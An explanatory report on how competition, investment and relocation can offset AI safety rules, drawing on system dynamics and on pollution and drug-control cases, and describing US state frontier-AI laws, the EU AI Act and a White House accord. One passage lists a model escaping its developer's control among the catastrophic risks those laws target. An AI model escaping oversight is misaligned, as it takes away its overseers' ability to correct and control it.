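# Policy Resistance to AI Safety Regulation: How Competition, Investment and Relocation Can Offset a Rule

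## What is policy resistance, and which AI safety rules could meet it?

Policy resistance occurs when responses to a policy reduce or undo its effect. For example, a government passes a rule and the people it binds comply. Then those people, their competitors, their investors and other governments adjust in ways that push the outcome back towards where it started. The term comes from system dynamics, a branch of management science that models companies, cities and economies as networks of feedback.

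In AI policy, the idea of policy resistance usually comes up as an objection to safety rules, which ask frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to manage the risk of very severe harm. A common version is that such rules only let someone less careful take the lead. President Trump made a similar argument to reporters in May 2026, after declining to sign a draft order on government review of new models. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). The order issued in June gives the government 30 days to review a system, less than some in the industry had expected. Whether the objection holds against a given rule depends on how much of the rule's effect the responses cancel, which could be anything from a negligible share to more than all of it.

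### A room with a thermostat

The heat in a living room is a stock, which in system dynamics means anything that accumulates and can be measured at a single moment. Flows change a stock, as when a radiator adds heat to the room in winter and the walls and windows leak it. A thermostat set to 21 degrees turns the radiator up when the room is colder than that and down when it is warmer. This is a balancing feedback loop, which Donella Meadows's *Thinking in Systems* (2008) defines as a loop that "opposes, or reverses, whatever direction of change is imposed on the system".

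A log fire in the same room creates a reinforcing loop. Heat makes the wood burn faster, and faster burning gives off more heat, until the logs run out. Delays also make the temperature overshoot. A radiator takes a quarter of an hour to warm up and keeps giving off heat after the valve closes, so the temperature swings above and below 21 degrees before it settles.

Now somebody who wants a cooler room opens a window and leaves the thermostat alone. The room would settle 4 degrees cooler if the radiator's output stayed the same, but the thermostat turns the radiator up. Opening the window is the policy here, and the thermostat provides a compensating feedback, a single chain of responses that pushes an outcome back towards where it was before. The room ends up between 17 and 21 degrees, with a higher fuel bill, even though nobody has disobeyed an instruction.

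### Forrester, Meadows and Sterman

Jay Forrester, a professor of management at MIT who had been developing system dynamics there since 1956, applied this picture to government programmes. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) wrote that social systems are "inherently insensitive to most policy changes" that people choose, and that some programmes do the opposite of what their designers wanted. His main case was the depressed American inner city, which he had modelled after long conversations with John F. Collins, a former mayor of Boston. Forrester tested four common programmes in the model and found that creating jobs, training the lowest-paid, sending federal money and building low-cost housing ranged from useless to harmful.

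The housing result shows the mechanism best. A city builds cheap homes to relieve what looks like a shortage. The homes attract poor families from elsewhere, and the buildings occupy land that employers might have used. People keep arriving until jobs are so scarce, and incomes so low, that the area is no more attractive overall than anywhere else. The city then has more housing, but its residents are no better off and quite possibly worse off. Forrester added a reinforcing loop to this balancing one: as the area gets poorer, the pressure for cheap housing rises, the city builds more of it, and the area declines further.

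The argument is striking, but it's weak evidence because the result comes from a model whose links Forrester chose himself. He acknowledged that such a model is "not derived statistically from time-series data". His 1971 paper also includes a model of the whole world, which allows a rough check on the method. In one run, the quality of life falls far enough by 2020 to stop population growth. In another, Forrester halves the "normal" birth rate from 1970, and population dips and then climbs again as better living conditions encourage births. He concluded that a birth control programme "may largely fail because other things will not remain equal". But world population kept growing past 2020, and the number of children per woman has roughly halved since 1970 without bouncing back. Forrester offered these runs as possible futures, so the mismatch counts somewhat less against his method. Still,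 a feedback loop can be plausible, and even real, but much weaker than a modeller assumes.

Meadows had been one of Forrester's students (Fisher, 2005, *The prophet of unintended consequences*). Her account of policy resistance focuses on people and their goals. Several parties try to move the same stock, each towards a different level. A policy that moves the stock takes it further from where the other parties want it, so they try harder to move it back. One of her examples is Romania, whose government outlawed most abortions in the 1960s to raise the birth rate. Births jumped, then fell most of the way back over the following years as families found other ways to limit births, many of them illegal and dangerous.

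Most later writers use the short definition from John Sterman, also of MIT, who describes policy resistance as the tendency of interventions to be "defeated by the response of the system to the intervention itself". But much of the literature uses "policy resistance" for cases where the system only weakened the intervention. Meadows's version is more useful for telling these cases apart, because it focuses on who wants to restore the earlier outcome and how long they will keep trying.

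### How much of the effect is left

Let D stand for the direct effect of a rule: the change it would cause if nobody adjusted to it except by complying. Let R stand for the effect that remains once people have responded. The offset share is the fraction of the direct effect that the responses cancel:

offset share = 1 − R/D

A value of 0 means no offset, and a value of 1 means the responses cancel the rule's entire effect. A value above 1 means the rule has backfired and the outcome is worse than with no rule.

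Suppose first that the response is proportional to the effect that remains, with a strength k. The remaining effect then equals the direct effect minus k times itself:

R = D − kR, and so R = D/(1 + k)

The offset share is k/(1 + k). In the living room, D is 4 degrees of cooling. If the radiator adds back one degree for every degree of cooling that remains, k is 1 and the room settles 2 degrees cooler, half the original effect. With k = 3 it settles 1 degree cooler, so the response has offset three quarters of the effect. Even with k = 9, a tenth of the effect remains. A proportional response can never cancel the whole effect, because the radiator stays turned up only while some cooling remains. If none remained, the radiator would drop back to its old output and the room would cool again.

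Things go differently if people keep adjusting for as long as any gap remains, and if each adjustment stays in place once they have made it. Say they close the gap at a rate a, as a fraction of whatever is left each month. Then

dR/dt = −aR, and so R = D e^(−at)

where t is the time in months. With a = 0.06, half the effect has gone in about 12 months (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.06), roughly three quarters in two years and 97% in five. A smaller gap slows the adjustment but reverses none of it, so the decay has nowhere to stop short of zero. A factory that has moved abroad doesn't come home because the gap has closed. The living-room equivalent is a housemate who nudges the dial up a little every few minutes until the room feels like 21 degrees again, window or no window.

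So continuing adjustment eventually offsets a policy completely, which a proportional response can't do, however strong it is. But even a rule whose effect decays to nothing has an effect before then. Summed over all the months, it equals D/a. With a = 0.06, that is as much as the full direct effect would achieve in about 17 months. For a rule meant to buy time for safety research, that might be most of what its supporters wanted.

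Neither formula produces backfire (a negative R), because in both the response weakens as the remaining effect shrinks and stops at zero. Backfire can occur if people respond to the rule's existence rather than to its remaining effect. If a rival government hears of a safety law, assumes that it has an opening and starts a crash programme that offsets 1.2 times the direct effect, then R is −0.2D and the offset share is 1.2. Reinforcing loops can also cause backfire, and so can delay. If people close the gap at 6% a month but react to its size more than about six months earlier, they keep adjusting after it has closed, and the outcome is worse than with no rule for a while before it recovers.

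Real cases will be messier than either formula. Because adjustment costs money, for example, a firm that seems determined to close a gap entirely may stop when closing the rest would cost more than it's worth. The rule's effect then decays for some time and levels off above zero. Someone who measures the effect only in the first year could easily conclude that it will disappear.

### What doesn't count as an offset

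A developer that simply ignores a rule is not an example of policy resistance. Disobedience stops the direct effect from arriving in the first place, and a regulator can answer it with inspectors and fines. Policy resistance can cancel the whole effect of a rule that everyone obeys to the letter, and stricter enforcement may do nothing about it. (Romania had some of each: women who used contraception more carefully were adjusting, and women who had illegal abortions were breaking the law.)

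Side effects on other outcomes are also a separate matter. If a compulsory audit makes an AI model more expensive, that may be a good reason to oppose the audit, but it doesn't reduce any safety the audit provides. An offset share therefore has to be calculated for a specific outcome. The same law might have an offset share of zero for the number of safety plans that companies publish and a large one for the probability of a disaster.

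The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best reason for insisting on the calculation. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he collected the arguments that opponents had made against the French Revolution, the widening of the vote and the welfare state, and found that they kept taking the same few forms. "Futility" is the claim that a reform will change nothing fundamental, which here means an offset share of 1. "Perversity" is the claim that it will worsen what it was meant to improve, which means an offset share above 1. His remaining type, "jeopardy", is the claim that the reform will endanger some earlier achievement, which is a side effect. People made both the futility and perversity arguments against reforms that went on to change a great deal, including universal suffrage. Hirschman also pointed out that these two arguments are hard to reconcile, because perversity depends on society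 being so volatile that a push in one direction moves it in the other, while futility depends on it being too rigid to move at all.

Some reforms do fail, and Hirschman never denied it, but his catalogue of arguments that reforms defeat themselves gives us reason not to accept such arguments by default. The catalogue could easily include Forrester's verdict that each of four urban programmes was "between neutral and detrimental". Anyone who predicts that an AI rule will defeat itself should explain who will respond, how, and roughly how much.

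Measuring how much of a rule's effect is offset requires a comparison with a world without the rule, which is harder than comparing before with after. Suppose an industry has 100 serious incidents a year, and the number would rise to 200 without a rule. If the only response to the rule were compliance, the number would be 140, but it is actually 170. The direct effect is 60 fewer incidents, the remaining effect is 30 fewer, and the offset share is one half. A newspaper would accurately report that incidents rose by 70% after the rule came in. Because AI is growing so fast, incidents could rise after almost any rule, good or bad.

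### The AI rules in question

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, but three states have passed their own. The first was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, and extends whistleblower protections. It is much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

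New York's RAISE Act was originally rather different from California's law but ended up close to a copy of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that it be amended. The amendment followed in March 2026 and, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, brought the state "neatly into alignment with California". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a model trained elsewhere is still covered if it is deployed or operating there.

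Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The leading developers must submit their safety frameworks to an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has kept to its own standards, not whether those standards are any good. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the catastrophic risks at issue as a model contributing materially to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, carrying out attacks autonomously or escaping its developer's control. The law starts in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, which gives companies time to prepare.

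MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three laws share nearly identical definitions and enforcement mechanisms, and that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard. Each law has a category of "large frontier developer", which KPMG (2026) summarises as a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. Developers below that threshold fall outside the category. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature warns that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need further legislation.

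If companies complied and nobody responded in any other way, these laws would do less than either their supporters or their opponents tend to imply. None of the three limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build it. They require a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The penalties are modest too. In Illinois they reach $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would lose at most 0.6% of a year's revenue to a repeat fine, and the biggest developers would lose a far smaller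 share.

Duties that cost little to comply with give companies little reason to relocate, sell up or race, so the offset share ought to be low. But the direct effect may be small as well. If a state passes a transparency law and little changes, the outcome alone won't show whether responses offset most of a real effect or the law had little effect to begin with.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires more. Every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the Act classes a model as posing "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate and adversarially test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual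 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, two hundred times the maximum in Illinois. Both the Act's direct effect and developers' motive to escape it should therefore be larger.

Washington has taken a different approach. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies commit to internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, to third-party evaluation, and to an independent board committee that reviews progress. The president called this "morally binding", but the accord has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House,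 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text leaves room for later "laws or regulations", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the accord as a start. If a signatory quietly drops its commitments, that will be disobedience, as far as a voluntary pledge can be disobeyed. Policy resistance would look more like all six companies keeping their commitments but losing customers to a company that never signed.

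*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has so far "actively opposed" state rules on frontier AI. The study nonetheless describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In Illinois, if Congress or a federal agency sets substantially equivalent requirements, a developer that meets them also satisfies the state law.

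### Competition, investment and relocation

Regulated companies might respond to these rules by taking more risk because a safeguard makes them feel safer, keeping a model just under a legal threshold, or lobbying to soften the law. Trump's objection concerns what happens around those companies. Competition offsets a rule when the rule slows one developer and rivals it doesn't bind speed up or win that developer's customers. Investment offsets it when investors move their money to companies, projects or countries where the rule doesn't apply. Relocation offsets it when a developer moves its training, staff or headquarters out of the regulator's reach, though New York's law still applies to a company that trains its model in another state and deploys it in New York.

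## What happened when pollution rules met firms that could move or adapt?

Economists worried that regulation would make factories relocate long before anyone had the same worry about AI developers. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, when a rich country tightens its environmental rules, dirty production moves to poorer countries with weaker ones. For greenhouse gases, this is usually called carbon leakage, and it can entirely defeat a rule's purpose because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

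### Carbon leakage

Suppose Europe makes its steelmakers pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. European steel becomes more expensive, some customers switch to Turkish or Indian steel, and steelmakers build the next blast furnace outside Europe. This shift of emissions abroad, called leakage, can also happen through fuel markets, without any company moving. As Europe burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and people elsewhere burn more.

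The leakage rate is the rise in emissions outside the regulated area divided by the fall inside it. If Europe cuts emissions by 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 12 million tonnes as a result, the rate is 12%. If nothing else responds, the leakage rate is also the offset share for global emissions.

Economists first estimated leakage with models of world trade. In *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (2012), Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford compared twelve models of a group of rich countries cutting emissions on their own. Leakage rates ranged from 5% to 19% and averaged 12%. Mustafa Babiker (2005) had obtained rates as high as 130%, meaning that the policy raised global emissions. He got these rates by assuming that buyers don't care which country their steel or chemicals come from and that bigger plants have lower unit costs, so that industry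 moves in bulk.

The EU emissions trading system, which began in 2005, caps the total emissions of power stations and heavy industry and requires each plant to hand in a permit for every tonne it emits. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, examined the carbon embodied in traded goods and found no evidence of leakage. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied companies that already operated in several regions and so could shift production most easily. They found no sign that the system had pushed emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014.

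The system did cut emissions; if it hadn't, an absence of leakage would mean little. Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones. The regulated firms reduced their emissions by 14% in the system's first phase and 16% in its second, with no detectable fall in jobs or output, according to *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova.

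The models predicted more leakage than the studies found partly because the early system cost firms little. Permits were less than €10 a tonne for much of the 2010s. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace causes roughly two tonnes of emissions, so even a steelmaker that bought every permit would have paid under €20 on a product worth several hundred. In practice, governments gave manufacturers most of their permits free, and plants had a reason to stay because they stopped receiving these permits if they closed. At €80 a tonne and with no free permits, the same steel would carry a charge of about €160, and evidence that ends in 2014 is of little use for predicting how firms would respond to that.

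The studies also can't measure leakage through fuel markets. A lower world coal price affects regulated and unregulated firms alike, so comparing them doesn't reveal its effect. In the models, this effect often accounts for much of the leakage. So there is good evidence that few factories left Europe in those years, but much weaker evidence that total leakage was close to zero.

### The battery recyclers

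Lead recycling in the United States went very differently. Nearly all American car batteries go to recycling plants, which smelt the old lead for new batteries. Smelting releases lead into the air, and doctors know of no safe level for children. In January 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the limit on airborne lead from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15. Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5.

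Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, studied the rule's effects on both sides of the border. Lead concentrations around American plants that had exceeded the new limit fell by about 44% relative to those around plants that already met it, so the rule would have looked successful to anyone who checked only American air.

Exports of used batteries to Mexico, flat from 2005 to 2008, quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. Five of the fifteen American recycling plants operating in 2007 had closed by then. In Mexico, value added at battery recyclers grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while other plants in the same broad sector shrank by about 2% on average.

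Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away, before and after the American rule changed. Near the plants, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.5%. The harm was detectable only among births in hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mostly serve poorer families. In those hospitals the share rose by 4.8 points, from a base of 12.8%, and the average baby was 38.5 grams lighter. These effects are larger than those in most other studies of pollution, but the plants were unusually dirty and the mothers unusually vulnerable.

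The timing of the export surge points to the American limit. Tanaka and colleagues tested the monthly figures for a break in the trend and found one between May and August 2009, a few months after the limit took effect. At the time, Irasema Coronado, who ran the environmental commission that Canada, Mexico and the United States share, told EcoAmericas that it was "hard to make a strong link" between the surge and Mexico's smelting rules. Exports had also risen in 2004, when the car-parts maker Johnson Controls built a recycling plant in Mexico, but only slightly.

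The total offset is harder to determine because nobody systematically measured airborne lead near the Mexican plants, and the study doesn't estimate how much American children gained. For infant health across the two countries, the offset share could be well below 1 or above it.

One estimate cited by Tanaka and colleagues put the annual cost of meeting the new limit at $9.6 million across fourteen plants. The industry made about a million tonnes of lead a year, so that is roughly $10 a tonne, at a time when lead sold for around $2,000. Some old plants probably had much higher costs than this average. But even a low-cost rule can move an industry if moving is cheap enough. Batteries and lead are both easy to truck, and Mexico already had recyclers with room to grow.

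### American manufacturing as a whole

Air pollution from US manufacturing fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008, even though output grew substantially. *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2018) splits the fall into changes in total output, changes in the mix of products, and changes in the pollution released per unit of the same product. Most of the fall came from cleaner production of the same products. If dirty industries had generally left the country, it would have come mainly from the change in the mix.

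Shapiro and Walker then built a model of how firms respond to regulation, productivity and trade. In the model, regulation works like a tax on pollution. That tax had to double over the period to match the data, and the increase explained most of the fall in emissions.

The split could miss some displacement. If a factory starts buying its dirtiest component from abroad, it makes the same product with less pollution, and the split counts that as a cleaner process. But this is unlikely to explain much of a 60% drop across nearly every industry. The battery recycling case involved fifteen plants, and Tanaka and colleagues say it may be unusual.

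### Rebound

People can also offset a rule without relocating. When a government requires more efficient appliances, running them gets cheaper, so people run them more. The rebound effect is the share of the expected energy saving that is lost as a result. If a new washing machine uses half as much electricity per load, a household that washes as often as before saves 50%. If it does 10% more loads, it saves 45%, so the rebound is 10% (5 of the expected 50 percentage points).

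William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, so rebound, the share of an expected saving that is lost, could exceed 100%. Most modern measurements are far lower. Lucas Davis (2008) analysed a trial in Bern, Kansas, in which households given efficient washing machines did 5.6% more washing. In *The Rebound Effect Is Overplayed*, Gillingham and colleagues (2013) estimated that such changes in behaviour usually offset 5% to 30% of the expected saving, and that the total loss was no more than 60% when they included effects on the wider economy.

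A Mexican programme that helped households replace old appliances did much worse. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) found that new refrigerators cut a household's electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of what planners had forecast, and that new air conditioners increased electricity use.

Much of the 75% shortfall in refrigerator savings came from an unrealistic forecast rather than rebound, since a fridge runs all day whatever it costs. The planners had assumed that the old fridges were older and less efficient than they were, and many of the new ones were bigger and had more features. The air conditioners are a better example of rebound, and of backfire, because families who could afford to run them on more hot days did so.

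### Acting before the rule arrives

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn proposed in 2008 that climate policy could speed up the burning of fossil fuels, an idea he called the green paradox. For example, an oil producer who can make $40 on a barrel today or $70 in ten years will wait, because at 5% interest the later profit is worth about $43 now. If a government announces a tax that will take $10 of the later profit, that value falls to about $37, and the producer extracts the oil today.

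The logic is sound, but researchers have struggled to find an effect of any size. In 1990 the United States passed a law to limit sulphur emissions from power stations starting in 1995, which gave owners of high-sulphur coal five years to sell as much as they could. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, found that coal prices did fall in those years. Power stations may have burned somewhat more coal, but the study found no evidence that they burned more high-sulphur coal. Existing rules and long-term contracts probably left them little room to do so.

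Landowners in North Carolina had more freedom to avoid a rule. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees, and the US Endangered Species Act restricts logging where it lives. A landowner who cuts down the pines before any birds arrive breaks no law. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, used data on more than 1,000 forest plots between 1984 and 1990. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to log it, and the younger the trees were when they were cut down.

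The rule was meant to protect woodpecker habitat, but it gave landowners a reason to destroy it, and the trees will take decades to grow back. In 1995 the government began offering a partial fix called a safe harbor agreement. A landowner agrees to look after the habitat, and in return any new birds that settle there bring no new restrictions.

### The waterbed

A cap on total emissions can completely cancel the effect of other climate policies. If emissions are capped at 1,000 tonnes and the government closes a coal plant that emits 50, the plant's owner can sell the 50 permits it no longer needs. The buyer then emits those 50 tonnes, and total emissions stay at 1,000. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. The offset share of the closure is 1, even if the system is working as designed.

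A fixed cap also makes leakage worse. When a steelworks leaves Europe, other European firms can use the permits it would have needed, so its emissions abroad come on top of an unchanged European total.

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap. It now falls by 4.3% a year and will fall by 4.4% a year from 2028, about twice the earlier rate, according to *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track* (2026) by IEEP, a European environmental think tank. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled some permits when a large surplus builds up. If a closing coal plant adds to that surplus, the EU now permanently cancels some of the plant's permits, which Grischa Perino (2018) described as a temporary puncture in the waterbed.

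*An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021) describes a flaw in this repair. If a government announces today that it will close a coal plant in fifteen years, firms expect permits to be cheap by then and save fewer now. The surplus shrinks, the EU cancels fewer permits, and total emissions can end up higher than if the government had done nothing.

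### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, left firms fewer places to escape its rules by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs, then common in fridges and aerosols, from non-members. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and stop importing fridges and air conditioners that contained CFCs from them. A manufacturer that moved to a non-member country would have lost its customers in every member country, and that loss would have grown as more countries joined.

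Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions changed each country's incentives, so that once enough countries had joined, a country would lose more by staying out than by giving up CFCs. Members hardly ever had to impose the restrictions, and by 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

The treaty also had a fund that paid poorer countries to convert their factories, and it gave them ten extra years to comply, so its success wasn't due to the trade restrictions alone. CFCs were also easier to regulate than carbon, since relatively few companies made them and the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes. The best-known setback came in the 2010s, when scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC and traced a large share to eastern China. The production behind them violated the treaty, and the emissions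 fell once the source became known.

### The EU's carbon border charge

*A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the EU protected its manufacturers with free permits for two decades, and created a border charge, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), to replace them. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen pay the EU carbon price on the emissions from producing these goods. The charge applies to goods sold in Europe, much as New York's AI law covers models deployed in New York. A steelmaker that moves from Germany to Turkey and keeps its German customers therefore doesn't escape it. Importers had to start reporting emissions in October 2023 and became liable for the charge in January 2026. It reaches its full level in 2034, according to S&P Global.

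Importers paying the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) can deduct any carbon price that the producer paid at home. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the European Commission settled the details in November and that Turkey's new trading system qualifies. The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon, since otherwise the EU collects the money. IEEP credits the charge with setting off a worldwide surge in carbon pricing. If that is right, the response adds to the policy's effect instead of reducing it.

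Exporters can avoid the EU's carbon border charge by selling to other countries, but this doesn't make their products any cleaner. Aytun, Berg and colleagues studied Turkish firms from 2019 to 2023, when the EU had announced the charge but nobody yet paid it. Firms with more exposure to the charge sold less to the EU and more to other countries. They also invested more, particularly in machinery. A World Bank working paper on reactions to the announcement found the same shift in exports. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with 3.2% lower exports of the covered products to the EU and 5.5% higher exports elsewhere. Those percentages apply to different starting amounts, so they don't mean that total sales rose.

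A country can also send Europe its cleanest steel and use the rest at home. India exported about 4 million tonnes of covered steel to the EU in 2025, and one relatively clean plant, at Hazira, can finish 8.6 million tonnes a year. Sandbag (2026), a climate think tank, estimates that the net annual cost to India could be as low as €79 million, without new investment or a change of technology. In that scenario, India's steel industry emissions would hardly change, even though the steel arriving in Europe would look much greener.

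It is still early to judge the EU's carbon border charge. In mid-January 2026, S&P Global saw no strong evidence that importers had rushed in goods before the charge took effect. Dolphin and Ferrucci, in *The EU's CBAM*, estimate that it adds an average of about 0.1% to the value of EU imports, although some steel and aluminium suppliers face far more. No border charge can stop leakage through fuel prices. In the twelve models that Böhringer and colleagues compared, border charges lowered average leakage from 12% to 8%.

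### What made the offset large or small

A firm weighs the cost of complying with a rule against the cost of escaping it. Making a tonne of cement releases well over half a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of €80 a tonne adds a large cost relative to the price of cement. But cement is heavy and cheap, and hauling it a few hundred kilometres by road uses up most of the profit. Plants far inland are therefore fairly safe from foreign competition, unlike those beside ports. The lead recycling industry moved even though its compliance cost was tiny by comparison.

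Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, argue that studies of whole economies find so little displacement because the industries with the highest pollution costs tend to be the hardest to move. An average across all industries can therefore hide large effects in a few.

Trade exposure matters separately from the cost of moving a plant. European power stations have had to buy most of their emissions permits since 2013, but German households can't buy electricity from India instead. Steel buyers can switch to a foreign supplier, so production can shift abroad even if no steelmaker moves a plant.

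How easily firms can avoid a rule depends on which products it covers, as well as which places. If the EU charges for imported steel but not for imported goods made of steel, a manufacturer can avoid the charge by shipping the finished part. On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), a product can be included only if carbon makes up at least 5% of its cost, imports supply at least 10% of the EU market, and its production emits at least 150,000 tonnes. The annual value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. The EU Council and Parliament still have to adopt the deal, which would also allow temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", as Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border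 levy* (2026) reports.

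## What happened when governments tried to cut the supply of drugs?

Drug policy is a harsher test than carbon pricing of whether a rule can keep its effect. A steelmaker that wants to avoid a carbon price has to build a plant somewhere else and find legal customers, while drug sellers have fewer such constraints and many of their customers are addicted. Breaking a drug law is disobedience rather than policy resistance, but in several cases an intervention first made a drug scarce, as intended, and researchers could then measure how sellers and users responded.

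### The methamphetamine shutdown of 1995

Anyone who knows some basic chemistry can make methamphetamine in a kitchen, but it requires ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, the active ingredients in many cold medicines, which only large industrial plants make. In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that had apparently supplied more than half of the ingredients for American methamphetamine.

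Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their old levels within eighteen months.

This resembles the decay formula from the start of the report, in which people keep adjusting for as long as any gap remains. Even so, if the fall in hospital admissions shrank steadily from 50% to nothing over eighteen months, the shutdown prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. It didn't noticeably reduce property or violent crime, though many people expect a drug shortage to do so.

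The market recovered because producers found other sources of the same ingredients. Congress regulated bulk powder in 1988 and ephedrine tablets in 1993. In 1996 it tightened the rules on other products containing the ingredients, but exempted blister packs. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reports that after each federal law, producers switched to products that remained unregulated, and many eventually turned to ordinary pharmacy cold remedies.

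Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of those too, usually by limiting how much a customer could buy and putting the packets behind the counter. Dobkin and colleagues used the different starting dates to compare states with and without a law. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36%, but the price didn't rise, and just as many people tested positive at work and in hospital. Users had probably switched to methamphetamine from outside their state, including imports from Mexico, which the DEA saw increasing around then. The offset share for consumption was therefore close to 1, as far as drug tests can show. It was much lower for the fires and toxic waste that home labs cause, so the laws still did some good.

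### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases an opioid called oxycodone over twelve hours. People who wanted the whole dose at once crushed the pill and snorted or injected it. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that turns gummy when crushed. Purdue made the change without a law requiring it, but the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the new pill and later encouraged others like it.

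Because the OxyContin pill changed nationwide at once, there was no unaffected state for comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before 2010, heroin deaths were nearly equal in the two groups and followed the same trend. Afterwards, they rose much faster where misuse had been common. States had 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, but total overdose deaths didn't change.

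Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in American heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That figure is less certain than the comparison between states because it assumes the pill would have had no effect in a state with no OxyContin misuse.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used monthly data to estimate when the trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths changed. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a significant downward break at that time, so a general crackdown on painkillers is unlikely to explain the change in oxycodone prescriptions.

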